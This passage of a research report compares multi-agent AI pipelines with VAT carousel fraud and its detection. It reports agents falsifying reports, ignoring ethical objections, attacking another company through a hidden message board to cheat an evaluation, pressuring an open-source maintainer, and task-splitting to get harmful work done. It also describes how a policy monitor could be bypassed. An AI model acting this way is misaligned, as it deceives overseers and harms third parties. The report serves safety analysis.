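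As a baseline, Wu and Gong had GPT-5.4 judge single actions without any information from other departments, and it caught 74% of the violating workflows with no false alarms. Some of the destinations have giveaway names like "leaked_pastebin", and one type of violation involves forged credentials, which an ordinary local check ought to catch. A good local check could have stopped most of these violations, so by a strict definition most of them aren't compositional. The side-channel cases are the best candidates for compositional violations, since the judge caught none of them.

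GPT-5.4 went ahead with 83.8% of the violating workflows when acting as an agent, but identified most of them as violations when acting as a judge. This suggests that many of its failures came from not checking whether an action was allowed, rather than from lacking the information to decide.

Wu and Gong also wrote a program with access to every department's rules and data labels. Its verdicts matched the benchmark's in 197 of the 200 cases, so the company as a whole had the information needed to judge nearly all of them. But Wu and Gong wrote both the rules and the cases, and real policies are unlikely to be this clear.

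The benchmark can't show how often such violations happen at work, because four-fifths of its cases are violations by design. If one task in a thousand at a real company had this structure, even a model that always went ahead would cause only one violation per thousand tasks. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026), which introduced the framework that Wu and Gong extended, compares its 120 cases to unit tests, which programmers write to check for one known fault each. It presents the cases as a diagnosis, not as a sample to generalise from, and it is sensible to treat Wu and Gong's cases the same way.

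Their results date from April 2026, and developers have since released newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6.1 Sol. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (November 2026), one later study of related behaviour, tested eight models on 648 tasks that each needed several tool calls. On average, the models finished a task without exceeding their authority in 33.7% of attempts. At least one attempt did so on 86% of the tasks, so a compliant route usually existed. The remaining attempts include some that simply failed to finish the task, and the study tested how agents use tools, not handovers between agents.

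*Beyond Goodhart's Law* (June 2026) found that agents under pressure took shortcuts, especially in multi-agent workflows, and that appeals to authority were the most reliable way to make them break a rule. Because those agents broke the rule themselves, the paper doesn't measure compositional violations, which arise even when every agent complies.

### Consistent parts, contradictory total

In *Locally Coherent, Globally Incoherent*, Kotawala (2026) studied systems that split a forecasting problem among several language models, and made sure that every component passed its local check. If one model gives a Republican a 60% chance of winning an election and another gives a Democrat a 60% chance, each estimate may be reasonable, but they can't both be right because they add up to more than 100%.

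Kotawala gave four models groups of logically linked questions and adjusted each model's answers so that they were consistent with one another. He then built combined forecasts by taking each answer from a randomly chosen model. Any contradiction in the result therefore came from the combination. Across 1,876 combined forecasts, the share with a contradiction depended on how the questions were linked:

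| Link between the questions | Forecasts with a contradiction |
|---|---|
| Exactly one of several outcomes will happen | 94% |
| One event is the opposite of the other | 66% |
| One event is "A or B" | 43% |
| One event is "A and B" | 33% |

These percentages count even tiny contradictions, so their size matters as well. Kotawala measures it as the distance from the combined forecast to the nearest consistent one. If exactly one of m outcomes will happen, and the estimates are p₁ to pₘ, the distance is usually

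|p₁ + … + pₘ − 1| / √m.

In his opening example, four models each estimate the chance that the largest stock-market launch by an American AI start-up in 2026 will come from a different sector. The four sectors cover every possibility, so the estimates should add up to 1. They add up to 2.50, which gives a distance of 1.50/2, or 0.75.

More capable models produced smaller contradictions, but not fewer. Kotawala repeated the test on questions with exactly one true outcome, using a group of models that included Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. Of 268 combined forecasts, 97.8% still contained a contradiction, but the average distance fell from 0.118 to 0.072, and only about a quarter of the forecasts had a distance above 0.10.

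He also proves that consistent components guarantee a consistent whole only when no constraint links questions from different components. Dividing a spending limit into fixed shares works for the same reason, since it replaces a constraint on the total with a separate one on each agent.

Telling the models about the constraint helped somewhat. When Kotawala showed each model the constraint and the other models' estimates on 20 groups of questions, the average distance fell from 0.519 to 0.298, but every group still had a contradiction. A planning agent that could go back to the other models eliminated the contradictions in all 200 trials, but used nearly seven calls per question. A simple calculation can also remove the excess without more calls if somebody has written down how the questions are linked.

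This is the clearest experimental evidence that compliant parts can together produce a violation. However, the experiment is quite different from a company's pipeline, because the main test simulates the division of work and the rule comes from probability theory.

### Pipelines that don't ask questions

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, simulated 15 ways groups of agents can go wrong. The machine-learning conference ICML lists the study as *Emergent Social Intelligence Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*. The agents were compliant in some tests but not in others.

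One test used ambiguous requests, such as a trip to "Springfield", a name that many American towns share. When GPT-4o handled a request alone, it asked what the user meant. In pipelines built from the same model, no agent asked in any of 12 runs. A planning agent chose one Springfield and wrote an itinerary for it, so the booking agents did nothing wrong, because the document they received was unambiguous. The planning agent is harder to excuse because it had the original request, although its instructions didn't tell it to ask questions.

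In another test, an engineer agent summarised a technical report on a product, a designer agent turned the summary into an advertisement, and a manager agent polished it. Each agent after the first saw only its predecessor's text. GPT-5 then rated the advertisement against the report on a scale from 1 (accurate) to 10 (invented claims). The averages for five products ranged from 5.67 to 7.33. A score of 4 to 6 means the advertisement left out an important limitation, for example by calling a device "beach-ready" when it was waterproof only in pools. Of the 61 distortions, 32 were omissions and 24 were exaggerations.

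All three agents did their assigned jobs, but no step checked the text for accuracy. Huang and colleagues didn't have a single agent write advertisements from the same reports, so some of the exaggeration may come from asking for an advertisement rather than from the chain of agents.

The closest match to a cumulative sum violation is a test in which five agents shared a server. The server had 20 units of computing power per round, and each agent was allowed to request between 2 and 8. If the total exceeded 20, the server gave each agent its request multiplied by (20/total)². If all five asked for 8, the total would be 40 and each would get only 2. Their combined requests exceeded the capacity under all three sets of instructions, including one that made staying within it their main goal. Unlike the agent that bought office supplies, these agents knew about the limit and received a report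 after each round. Some kept their requests high anyway and left the others to cut back.

A narrow check can let an error through. In a medical experiment, Huang and colleagues planted an error by telling one of five agents to prefer the wrong treatment. A later agent audited the plan, but only for allergies, unsafe combinations and dosing errors. The final plan was right in all ten runs when the later agents were told nothing about the faulty agent's standing, and wrong in all ten when their instructions described it as highly experienced.

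Some of the other tests involve deception. In one, an agent relaying information to a partner could keep the best targets for itself, and it falsified 72 of 128 reports. Such results matter for the safety of agent groups, but carefully checking that one agent's messages would have revealed the deception.

### Teams that drop ethical limits

*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared teams of agents with a single agent that used the same model. Five of the eight authors work at Anthropic, whose models were the main ones studied. Ten of the 12 tasks asked for a business proposal in a situation like one in which American regulators had accused a real company of breaking the law. One client was a regional bank that wanted higher profits, a goal that the lender Countrywide Financial had pursued through discriminatory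 lending. The other two tasks asked for software, one program to recommend news articles and another to decide, on a limited budget, which hospital patients to treat for sepsis.

An AI judge scored the proposals for business value and for adherence to Anthropic's published principles. With Claude Opus 4.1, teams scored higher than single agents on business value but 2.92 points lower on ethics, on a scale from 1 to 7. Single agents refused more tasks, which raised their ethics scores, but the gap was still 2.27 points when refusals were excluded. Human raters of 74 of the proposals also found the teams' work less ethical, by a somewhat smaller margin.

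Part of the explanation fits a compositional violation. Agents with narrow jobs, such as searching the web or projecting revenue, did those jobs without considering the ethics of the whole proposal. Agents working alone always saw the whole problem and always discussed its ethics.

The rest of the explanation doesn't fit, because the chains weren't compliant throughout. When some agents raised ethical concerns, their colleagues ignored them and stopped emailing them. In one of the software runs, an agent planned to maximise misinformation and asked a colleague for approval. The colleague had written a more balanced algorithm itself but approved the plan without comment. These agents had the relevant information and failed to act on it.

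The gap also depends on the model. With the newer Claude Opus 4.5, it shrank from 0.483 to 0.045 (on a scale from 0 to 1) on the business proposals and from 0.154 to 0.007 on the sepsis task, but stayed at about 0.142 on the news task. Shen and colleagues found no consistent gap for the two OpenAI models they tested. Better training of individual agents can evidently remove much of this problem, but it is less likely to help with side channels or daily totals, where the agent lacks the facts it needs.

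### What a chain does to context

How agents are connected determines how much of the original task each one receives. In a chain, an agent gets only what the previous one produced. In a star, a central agent hands out the work and collects the results. In a mesh, every agent can write to every other.

Researchers compared these layouts by giving GPT-4o agents openly harmful requests. On programming tasks, the chain completed 42.5% of the requests, the star 17.5% and the mesh 20.6%. The agents in the chain refused only 8% at the planning stage. After that, each agent had a design or a piece of code to work on, which gave it less reason to object than the original request would have.

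On web browser tasks, though, the star was the worst layout. It completed 31% of harmful requests, compared with 16% for the chain, 10% for a single agent and 7% for the mesh. The mesh may have done well because all its agents could read the whole request and refuse it, but the experiments didn't isolate the cause. GPT-5.4 completed none of the harmful programming requests in any layout, so the effect isn't inevitable.

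Shen and colleagues also tested 90 arrangements of 3 to 16 agents in their consultancy teams and found that the arrangement made little difference to the ethics gap. Recommending one layout as safe would be premature. The requests in the layout experiments were also harmful from the start, so the first agent could have refused them. The results show how a chain can hide a task's purpose from later agents, but they don't measure violations by chains in which every agent complied.

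### Three incidents

*Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, 2026) discusses three real cases and argues that groups of agents often lack the safety properties of their members. That claim is broader than the one examined here, and only one of the cases resembles a compositional violation.

In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign in which a hacking group divided harmful work into tasks that looked harmless and had Claude agents carry them out. As in carousel fraud, the organisers arranged the work so that each step could pass inspection separately. The case confirms that people can exploit this weakness on purpose, but it isn't evidence that ordinary business pipelines break rules by accident.

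In August 2026, OpenAI researchers described how its agents had attacked Hugging Face, another AI company, while trying to get the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation. The agents coordinated through a hidden message board, and one cited its peers' participation as a reason to continue. OpenAI had deliberately turned off its monitoring for these evaluations and was using models that were less likely to refuse requests. Anderson thinks agents were unlikely to find the message board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat.

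The same month, the UK AI Security Institute reported that during a cybersecurity test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had pressured the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code. Some copies of the model used accounts that agents in other test runs had created.

In both cases the agents broke rules themselves, so an investigator could have found the attack, or the pressure on the maintainer, from one agent's record alone. The incidents are evidence that agents can coordinate without being asked, and they may justify closer monitoring of individual agents. But they don't show what happens when every agent complies.

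### No count from real pipelines

None of these experiments or incident reports counts compositional violations in pipelines that companies use for ordinary work. Such a count would be hard to make, because a company usually notices a breach only if something checks the rule. In the purchasing example, no step added up the day's payments, so the company would have had no incident to report.

The estimate of missing trader fraud relied on paired trade figures. A similar estimate for chains of AI agents would need two independent records of each handover, one from each side.

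## Matching records from both sides of each handover

Bookkeepers have long used the double-entry method, which records each amount twice, as a debit in one account and a credit in another. Total debits should therefore equal total credits. If they don't, someone has made a mistake.

When B, the missing trader in the carousel, sells phones to C, the buffer, for €950,000 plus €190,000 of VAT, both companies record the sale.

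| Company | Debits (€) | Credits (€) |
|---|---|---|
| C, the buyer | Stock 950,000; VAT to reclaim 190,000 | Owed to B 1,140,000 |
| B, the seller | Owed by C 1,140,000 | Sales 950,000; VAT to pay 190,000 |

Each company's books balance, which proves little because one bookkeeper writes both entries and can make an invented sale balance too. Comparing the two companies' books is a better test. The VAT that C wants to reclaim on a purchase from B should equal the VAT that B has to pay on that sale. If C invented the purchase, B's books would have no matching sale unless B helped.

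In a 1987 paper, David Clark, a computer scientist at MIT, and David Wilson, of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney, turned such practices into a model for computer security. They thought earlier work had concentrated on the secrecy the military needed and neglected the integrity businesses needed. NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems*, which covers a meeting held that October to discuss the paper, lists the model's main elements as well-formed transactions, separation of duties and an audit trail.

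A well-formed transaction changes data only through an approved program that keeps the data consistent. A clerk can't edit an account balance directly, for example, but can run a program that posts a debit and the matching credit. Separation of duties means different people handle different parts of a job. In Clark and Wilson's purchasing example, the parts are ordering the goods, recording their arrival, recording the invoice and approving payment. Someone who controlled all four could pay a fictitious company for goods that never came.

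The model also includes a procedure like an audit. It balances the books and then checks them against the outside world, for example by counting the stock in a warehouse. Without that check, a company could keep consistent books about goods it doesn't have.

### How a tax authority matches invoices

A traditional VAT return contains only totals. C's return gives its total input tax for the period, so an officer can't tell that €190,000 of it relates to B. To match C's claim with B's declaration, the authority needs data on individual sales.

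A tax authority can get the data by having businesses send a list of their sales and purchases with each return. Slovakia has required this since January 2014 for transactions above a certain value. The authority can then look for each invoice in both parties' lists, but only once both lists are in. If C files monthly and B files quarterly, C's claim may stay unmatched for two months even if nothing is wrong.

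Reporting each invoice soon after the sale shortens the wait. Businesses in Spain's scheme have four days to report. Italy goes further with an arrangement known as clearance. The seller sends each invoice to a state platform, which checks the format and forwards the invoice to the buyer. Without an invoice from the platform, the buyer can't deduct the VAT. The buyer, seller and tax authority therefore all have the same version of the invoice.

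The platform checks only the form of the invoice. The authority later uses its databases to compare the tax that businesses have declared and paid. According to the European Commission, Italy has required electronic invoices for domestic sales to businesses and consumers since 1 January 2019, with some exceptions. IBFD (2025), a tax research organisation, notes that Italy was the first EU country to do so in the private sector on such a scale.

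Digital reporting of sales between businesses in different EU countries starts on 1 July 2030. Countries that already have real-time reporting of domestic sales must align it with the EU standard by 1 January 2035, according to the European Commission (2025). Both dates are in the Council of the EU's *Directive 2025/516* (2025), and a 2026 news report, Politis' *VAT in the Digital Age*, still lists 2030 and 2035 as milestones. The new reports will cover sales like A's cross-border sale of phones to B, which a purely domestic system misses.

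### Measured effects in Italy and Slovakia

*Digitalization and Cross-Border Tax Fraud* (Heinemann and Stiller, 2023) estimates how Italy's change affected missing trader fraud. Like the estimates of EU-wide losses, it uses mirror statistics, comparing the exports to Italy that other EU countries reported with the imports that Italy reported. An excess of reported exports over reported imports suggests fraud.

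They used monthly figures for individual products in 2018 and 2019, the years before and after the change. For comparison, they used products on which Italy already made the buyer pay the VAT directly to the treasury, which leaves a missing trader no tax to keep. The gap in the table is the natural logarithm of the ratio of exports to imports, so 0.26 means exports were about 30% higher than imports.

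| Products | Average gap in 2018 | Average gap in 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Open to missing trader fraud | 0.26 | 0.07 |
| Already protected | 0.03 | −0.03 |

The raw fall is much larger than the effect they attribute to e-invoicing. They estimate that effect as a reduction of about 7%, after allowing for lasting differences between products and exporting countries and for monthly changes common to both groups. When they instead compared Italy with Greece, Lithuania, Romania and Slovakia, the estimate was about 18%.

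The estimates in euros vary even more. The working paper found that e-invoicing cut Italy's losses to missing trader fraud by €0.6 billion to €1 billion in 2019, while a later version put the reduction at €2.2 billion to €2.6 billion. Italy's finance ministry estimated that e-invoicing raised VAT revenue by €1.7 billion to €2.1 billion that year. That figure should include the effect on every kind of evasion, so the lower estimate for missing trader fraud looks more plausible. Even that estimate far exceeds the system's running cost of up to €20 million a year, although businesses also had their own costs.

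The link between the narrowing gap and fraud is less certain. Reported imports rose, while reported exports showed no clear change. Honest traders may have replaced the fraudsters, as Heinemann and Stiller suggest, but importers may also have started to report more fully. In 2019, Italy replaced quarterly or half-yearly reports of cross-border invoices with monthly ones, though it postponed the first deadline until the end of April. The working paper also suggests that fraudsters shift to similar products, in which case a narrower gap in one group of goods overstates the overall gain.

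The Slovak evidence is weaker. *How to Combat Value-Added Tax Refund Fraud* (Andrew and Baer, 2023), a note for the International Monetary Fund (IMF), reports that the accuracy of data in VAT returns rose from around 80% to 96% after businesses had to list their transactions. The lists also sped up investigations into missing traders. Slovakia's tax administration calculated that the share of potential VAT the country failed to collect fell from 41% in 2012 to 26.3% in 2017.

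But the lists were part of a plan with 50 measures that also included financial guarantees from risky traders, tougher penalties and specialised courts. Without a comparison group, nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from matching.

By comparing totals, Slovak officials had already found in 2013 that businesses were claiming back more VAT on imports than importers had declared. The difference was a clear sign of refund fraud, but identifying the false claims requires comparing records invoice by invoice.

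Some fraudsters adapted to the new checks by splitting a large false claim among several companies, so that each part was less likely to trigger an inspection. Slovak officials call this multi-cell fraud. It exploits the same weakness as three $90 purchases under a $100 limit.

### A perfect match with nothing paid

Matching catches a buyer who claims more VAT than the seller charged, or who invents a seller. It also catches a missing trader that never declares its sale. But B can evade it by declaring everything correctly and then not paying the VAT.

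Matching compares R(s), the VAT the buyer claims, with T(s), the VAT the seller charged. It doesn't compare T(s) with P(s), the VAT the seller has settled. When B sells to C, R and T are both €190,000, so the records match. P is zero, but that figure is in the treasury's payment records, where a zero is normal until B's tax is due.

E-invoicing can still reduce the loss by warning officials earlier. A new company that invoices almost €1 million in its first week warrants a visit. If B could complete one loop a week, it would take €2.47 million in a 13-week quarter, but only €570,000 if officials closed it down after three weeks. The saving depends on officials acting on the data, because the matching records give them no reason to stop D's refund.

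### Recounting from the original evidence

In an agent pipeline, the operator can compare what one agent passed on with what the next one relied on, and both with the original evidence. Kurady and colleagues propose a detector that does this in four stages:

1. It collects every relevant event, such as a message, tool call, approval or handover, in a log that nobody can alter. It numbers and dates the events and puts them into a common format, with links to the raw records.
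2. It reconstructs the state of the work from those records, and keeps the company's policies in a form that software can read.
3. It tests whether each step met its local policy, and separately whether the whole trace met the policies that apply to it.
4. It looks for traces in which every step passed but the whole failed, and assigns each one to a type of violation. It flags any that fit no known type for further study.

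The detector must never give a verdict from part of the history if the policy concerns all of it. It must also recount quantities from the raw records, using the policy's own definitions, instead of accepting the pipeline's totals or summaries.

The appropriate repair depends on where the relevant information changed or disappeared.

| Violation | Repair | In the earlier example |
|---|---|---|
| Authority creep | Trace the gate's count back to the original evidence | Start from the four flags, not the one that remained |
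| Threshold laundering | Repeat the existing test on the final figure | Test losses of $285,000 instead of $210,000 |
| Cumulative sum violation | Add a test for the total | Compare $270 of purchases with the $250 daily limit |
| Context collapse | Make the decision again from the original document | Use the full application, including the pending lawsuit |

Threshold laundering takes the least work to detect, since it requires only one recalculation and one comparison. To check a cumulative sum, the detector has to keep a running total and know which events belong to the same customer, company or budget.

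For authority creep, the detector has to do a recount and also apply the policy's definition of an exception to decide which removals were justified.

Kurady and colleagues report no detection rate, false-alarm rate or processing time, and they list test datasets among the tasks for future research. They acknowledge that monitoring whole traces isn't new. Their design reasonably describes what a detector would need, but there is no evidence yet of how well it would work.

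### Checking an action before it runs

*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) describes FORGE, a related system that does have test results. FORGE checks an agent's actions against a written policy and blocks any that break it.

FORGE records messages, tool calls and tool results as points in a graph, with an arrow from each event to any later event it may have influenced. When an agent tries to send an email, for instance, FORGE follows the arrows backwards to find everything that could have affected the email. A policy might forbid emailing an outsider if that history includes both untrusted content and confidential data. Policies are written in the query language Datalog, so the same facts always give the same verdict.

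| Test | Measure | Without FORGE | With FORGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document with a planted instruction to email out secrets | Leaks in 5 trials | 5 | 0 |
| Drug-safety research by several agents | Unapproved database accesses in 15 trials | 40 | 0 |
| AgentDojo, a benchmark of planted instructions | Successful attacks | 14.1% | 0.9% |
| Airline customer service | Tasks completed | 74.7% | 81.5% |
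| Retail customer service | Tasks completed | 86.3% | 87.4% |

In the drug-safety test, five specialised agents assessed whether a type of drug was linked to a health problem. In each session, an agent needed a supervisor's approval before consulting the American database of drug labels. Without FORGE, agents usually skipped this step. FORGE blocked them, and they then asked for approval and tried again, which raised the average time from 59.4 to 67.3 seconds. All 15 answers were correct with or without FORGE.

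Blocking can also stop useful work. On AgentDojo, it reduced the share of ordinary tasks that agents completed from 83.7% to 62.5%. A stricter policy cut successful attacks slightly further, to 0.6%, but agents completed only 33.2% of ordinary tasks. The customer service gains weren't universal, since Gemini 3.1 Pro did slightly worse on the airline tasks with FORGE. The median check in that test took less than a millisecond.

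Most of these tests involve an agent that breaks a rule itself, by leaking a secret or skipping an approval. They show that FORGE can enforce a policy that depends on an action's history, but they don't measure how well it catches compositional violations.

The rule in the drug-safety test would also be weak in the supplier-vetting pipeline, because it requires an approval but doesn't test whether the supervisor checked anything first. An attestation signed in advance could satisfy a rule like it. Palumbo and colleagues describe a better model in a case study of a coding assistant, where FORGE blocks the assistant from publishing code until security scans have covered every recent edit. That rule compares the action with the work it depends on, so a statement that the scans took place isn't enough.

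FORGE's guarantee that forbidden actions won't run holds only if every relevant action passes through it and its records of events are accurate. An agent could get round it by opening a network connection outside the monitored tools. The guarantee also covers only the written policy. FORGE can use a language model to translate a policy from English, but the translation may leave out a condition, so someone has to check it.

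### Following data from one tool to the next

FORGE tracks whole messages and tool results, but checking some rules requires finer records, down to the rows of a database. *Agentic Data Environments* (Ang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a tax agent that reads receipts and fills in a table of business expenses. One rule is that every expense must come from a receipt. If the agent invents the purchase of a Porsche, that expense has no matching receipt, much as a false VAT claim has no matching sale.

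A database can enforce this rule as it runs the agent's query. Ang and colleagues tested the method on five database systems and found almost no slowdown on a standard set of queries. Their software adds the rule to the query, which avoids storing the full origin of each result, a step that can make queries more than 10,000 times slower. When they asked language models to judge whether queries broke a simple rule, the models scored only 0.4 on F1, a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect.

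Checking each query separately can miss a violation. Suppose an agent is allowed to see total travel costs but not what any one person spent. It asks for a department's total and gets €48,200, then asks for the total without one employee and gets €45,900. Both queries are allowed, but subtracting one answer from the other reveals that the employee spent €2,300. The violation comes from combining the answers, so detecting it requires a record of both queries and how they relate.

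It becomes harder once the answers leave the database, because the database's record of where each figure came from stops at its own output. The agent might do the subtraction in a Python script, save the result to a file and paste it into a prompt. Ang and colleagues want the same rule to apply whatever form the information takes, but they present this as a research goal. Wu and Gong attempt it with labels that stay attached to information as agents rewrite it, but their method labels too much, which causes false alarms.

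### Reconciling the ten suppliers

In the purchasing pipeline, the vetting agent signed an attestation for ten suppliers but finished checking only four before its session ended. The company then paid all ten. An auditor could compare the records in pairs.

| Records | Suppliers that match | Problem found |
|---|---|---|
| Payments and invoices | 10 of 10 | None |
| Payments and attestation | 10 of 10 | None |
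| Attestation and completed checks | 4 of 10 | Suppliers 5 to 10, who received €200,000, have no complete vetting |

The log of completed checks is the record that exposes the violation. Comparing payments with the attestation shows that the payment agent relied on a real statement, but not that the statement was true. Comparing C's claim with B's invoice has the same limit.

The log has to record the result of each check. Vetting a supplier takes three checks, so ten suppliers need 30 results. The log contains 12 results for the first four suppliers and perhaps one for the fifth, whose vetting was under way when the session ended. An auditor who only looked for each supplier's name in the log might wrongly count the fifth as vetted.

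An agent that overstates its work in an attestation could also overstate it in a log, so it also matters who writes the log. The software that runs the agent's tools can record each search as it happens, and the registries and bank may have their own records. Smyth and colleagues used this kind of record to compare agents' claims about reviewing files with the files the agents had opened.

The company can turn the audit into a gate by running the comparison just before each payment. In the style of FORGE's policies, the rule would be:

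`Deny(a) :- Payment(a, s), not Vetted(s).`

This blocks payment a to supplier s unless s counts as vetted, which should require all three results, not just an attestation. At 17:00 the gate would release €100,000 to the first four suppliers and hold the other €200,000. Unlike a tax authority waiting for B to pay, the company could then finish the missing checks itself and release the rest.

The rule that a director must approve more than €250,000 of such payments in a day still needs a separate test on the total.

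### What limits reconciliation

A comparison needs both records to survive. If an underwriting component deletes a flag instead of marking it as resolved, nobody can recount the flags later, and Kurady and colleagues call the violation undetectable in principle. The company should therefore store the raw records where the agents can't delete them. Some outside tools keep no log. Even complete records may contain errors, because a program may misread a date or count one insurance loss twice when it appears under two claim numbers.

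If one supplier appears under two names, its payments are totalled separately, and each total may stay below a limit. If the software merges two suppliers with similar names, the vetting of one may seem to cover the other. Keeping more history fixes neither problem. An ordinary pipeline may make these mistakes by accident, whereas the people behind multi-cell fraud split claims between companies on purpose.

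Other policies require a judgement that can't be reduced to a count, such as whether to accept a near match on a sanctions list. Having a second language model review these judgements helps only to the extent that its mistakes differ from the agent's, and giving the two jobs to separate copies of one model doesn't make their mistakes differ. Suppose the agent and the checker each misjudge one case in ten. If their mistakes are independent, both will be wrong in about one case in a hundred. If they misjudge the same cases, both will be wrong in one case in ten, and the checker will catch none of the agent's errors.

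Full reconciliation is also expensive, and its storage and processing costs grow with the length of the trace and the number of quantities to recount. For context collapse, Kurady and colleagues concede that remaking the decision from the original documents costs nearly as much as not automating it.

Tax authorities have the same difficulty. Andrew and Baer expect Slovakia's transaction lists to be very costly for businesses, and they report that many administrations with large reporting requirements have received more data than they use. The IMF generally advises authorities to base their requests for information on risk. That saves money, but authorities must then choose which transactions to examine, and the Slovak fraudsters split their claims to avoid being chosen.

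## Searching the whole network for suspicious patterns

A network search can help a tax authority choose which firms to audit even when all their invoices match. Each trader is a node, and the sales between two traders form a link weighted by their value. The search looks for firms whose own features and trading partners resemble those of known fraudulent firms.

### Scoring every firm in Bulgaria

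Alexopoulos and colleagues tried this on all 312,762 businesses registered for VAT in Bulgaria, using their monthly returns for 2016 and 2017. They trained their model on the first 23 months and then predicted which firms the tax authority would class as high-risk in December 2017. In an average month, about 1% of firms were classed as high-risk.

The model first scores each firm from 49 features, such as its number of employees, its labour costs and the kinds of sales it declares. A few features already describe the firm's connections, including what share of its trade is with high-risk firms. XGBoost, a machine-learning method that adds up the results of many small decision trees, turns these features into a probability pᵢ for each firm i.

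The model then adds the structure of the network. It builds a table with a row and a column for every firm, in which the entry for firms i and j is

aᵢⱼ / √((dᵢ + τ)(dⱼ + τ)) + α·pᵢ·pⱼ.

Here aᵢⱼ is the value of trade between the two firms in both directions, dᵢ is firm i's total trade, τ is the average of those totals, and α is a weight, set at 0.01. The first term is large if the two firms do much of their trade with each other. Dividing by their totals stops a firm such as an electricity company from dominating the table just because everyone buys from it. The second term is large if both firms already look risky, even if they have never traded. It adds 0.0072 to the entry for two firms with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, but only 0.0001 if both probabilities are 0.1.

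Eigendecomposition, a standard technique from linear algebra, condenses each firm's row to 200 numbers, so that firms in similar positions get similar numbers. A second XGBoost model learns from these numbers and produces the final score. The calculation took almost three hours on a laptop. The final score predicted the December list better than XGBoost did without the network.

Of the firms on that list, 64% had already been on it in November, so the harder test is to predict the newcomers.

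| Firms reported | Newcomers among them | Precision | Precision among the extra firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 40 | 80% | 80% |
| 200 | 100 | 50% | 40% (60 of 150) |
| 500 | just over 120 | about 24% | about 7% (20 of 300) |
| 2,000 | just over 140 | about 7% | about 1% (20 of 1,500) |

Precision is the share of reported firms that really were newcomers. It falls as the list gets longer because the model ranks its clearest cases first. The last column matters most to an authority deciding where to stop. If an audit costs €2,000 and each newcomer caught saves €50,000, an extra audit pays for itself when it has at least a 4% chance of success, so the authority should extend the list to 500 firms but not to 2,000. Honest firms also lose time to audits, which is a reason to stop earlier.

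Even the longest list misses most newcomers. Alexopoulos and colleagues put the number of newcomers at 500, in which case 2,000 reports include about 28% of them. Their other figures suggest a lower share. If 1% of all firms were high-risk and 36% of those were new, there were about 1,100 newcomers, and the model found about one in eight.

### A risk list is not proof of fraud

The model predicts which firms the authority will put on its own risk list, and many of those firms may be honest. About half of the model's top 200 firms joined the list, but this 50% isn't directly comparable with the success rate of the authority's usual procedure, which is based on frauds found by audit. In that procedure, automatic rules flag 15,000 returns a month, further selection cuts these to 500, and audits identify 100 taxpayers, or 20%, as part of a fraud. If only one in five of the roughly 100 firms that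 joined the list were fraudulent, the model's top 200 would contain about 20 frauds. The true number may well be higher, since these are the newcomers with the highest scores, but the study doesn't measure it.

The features are also a subset of the criteria that the authority uses to set its priorities, so the model could do well partly by imitating the officials. If they overlook some type of fraud, the firms behind it enter the training data as low-risk, and the model learns to classify them that way. Alexopoulos and colleagues acknowledge this selection bias, which arises because the authority audits only firms it already suspects. Some of the apparent false alarms may also be frauds that nobody has caught. Audits of randomly chosen firms would help settle both questions, but many authorities are unwilling to give up the revenue that better-targeted audits would bring in.

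A second version of the method looks for groups instead of individual firms. It splits the network in two and keeps splitting each part until the groups are small. This produced 17 groups in which more than a tenth of the firms were already known to be high-risk. The groups rarely had more than 30 members, and in most of them between 23% and 83% of the firms were high-risk. This version is worse at ranking individual firms, finding no more than 100 newcomers in 2,000 reports, but it gives investigators a possible ring to look into, not just a single missing trader.

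### Looking for loops

Both Bulgarian methods add together the sales in each direction between two firms, which discards the information about who sold to whom. Neither looks for goods moving in a circle. Tax officials in the Indian state of Telangana had a reason to keep the direction of each sale, because they were dealing with circular trading.

Mathews, Mehta and colleagues (2017), in *An algorithmic approach to handle circular trading in commercial taxing system*, describe how this fraud works. A dealer leaves some real sales out of its tax return. To hide the gap, it sets up fictitious dealers and reports a large volume of invented sales among them in a loop. Each dealer in the loop buys and sells at almost the same price, so its input tax offsets its output tax and little tax is due on the invented sales. The treasury loses tax on the real sales that the dealer left out, and the invented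 sales serve as camouflage, unlike the sales in a carousel.

To remove the camouflage, the algorithm adds sales to the network one at a time, in the order they took place, and checks whether each new sale closes a loop. If a sale closes several loops, the algorithm starts with the one whose largest and smallest tax amounts are closest together.

Suppose A sells to B with 15,000 rupees of tax, B sells to C with 14,900, and C then sells to A with 14,800. The last sale closes a loop with a spread of 200. If it also closes an honest loop in which the other two sales carry 6,000 and 9,000 of tax, that loop has a spread of 8,800, so the algorithm removes the suspicious one first. Subtracting 14,800 from each of its three sales leaves 200, 100 and nothing. The sale from C to A has now gone, which breaks the honest loop as well, but the two genuine sales in it survive for officials to examine. (The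 paper's overview says to subtract the spread, here 200, but that would leave the loop in place, so it presumably means the smallest amount.)

Loops also form by accident. A wholesaler sells paper to a printer, the printer sells leaflets to a garage, and the garage repairs the wholesaler's vans. The sales records in the paper's example give the seller, buyer, time and tax but not the goods, so this loop differs from a fraudulent one only in its amounts. Nearly equal amounts are a better clue to fraud than the loop itself, but they can also be a coincidence. The algorithm removes every loop, including innocent ones. Mathews and colleagues ran it on dealers already known to have taken part in circular trading, so their results show that it can untangle a known case but don't show that a loop identifies a guilty dealer.

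It would also struggle with the carousel in the worked example. The two cross-border sales carry no VAT, so the tax amounts in that loop vary widely: €0, €190,000, €192,000 and €0. Comparing prices would work better, since they differ by only €50,000 in a million, but it wouldn't help with an open carousel, which has no loop to find.

In a larger network, officials first need to know where to look. *Representation Learning on Graphs to Identifying Circular Trading* (Mehta, Bhargava and colleagues, 2022) used 77.8 million invoices from 388,448 taxpayers in Telangana. The software takes random walks from trader to trader and maps traders close together if their surroundings in the network are similar. A clustering program then picks out the dense areas, where officials can apply the loop algorithm. The paper reports that this uncovered several communities of circular traders, but it gives no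 false-alarm rate, and honest firms in one industry may also trade densely with one another.

### From traders to agents

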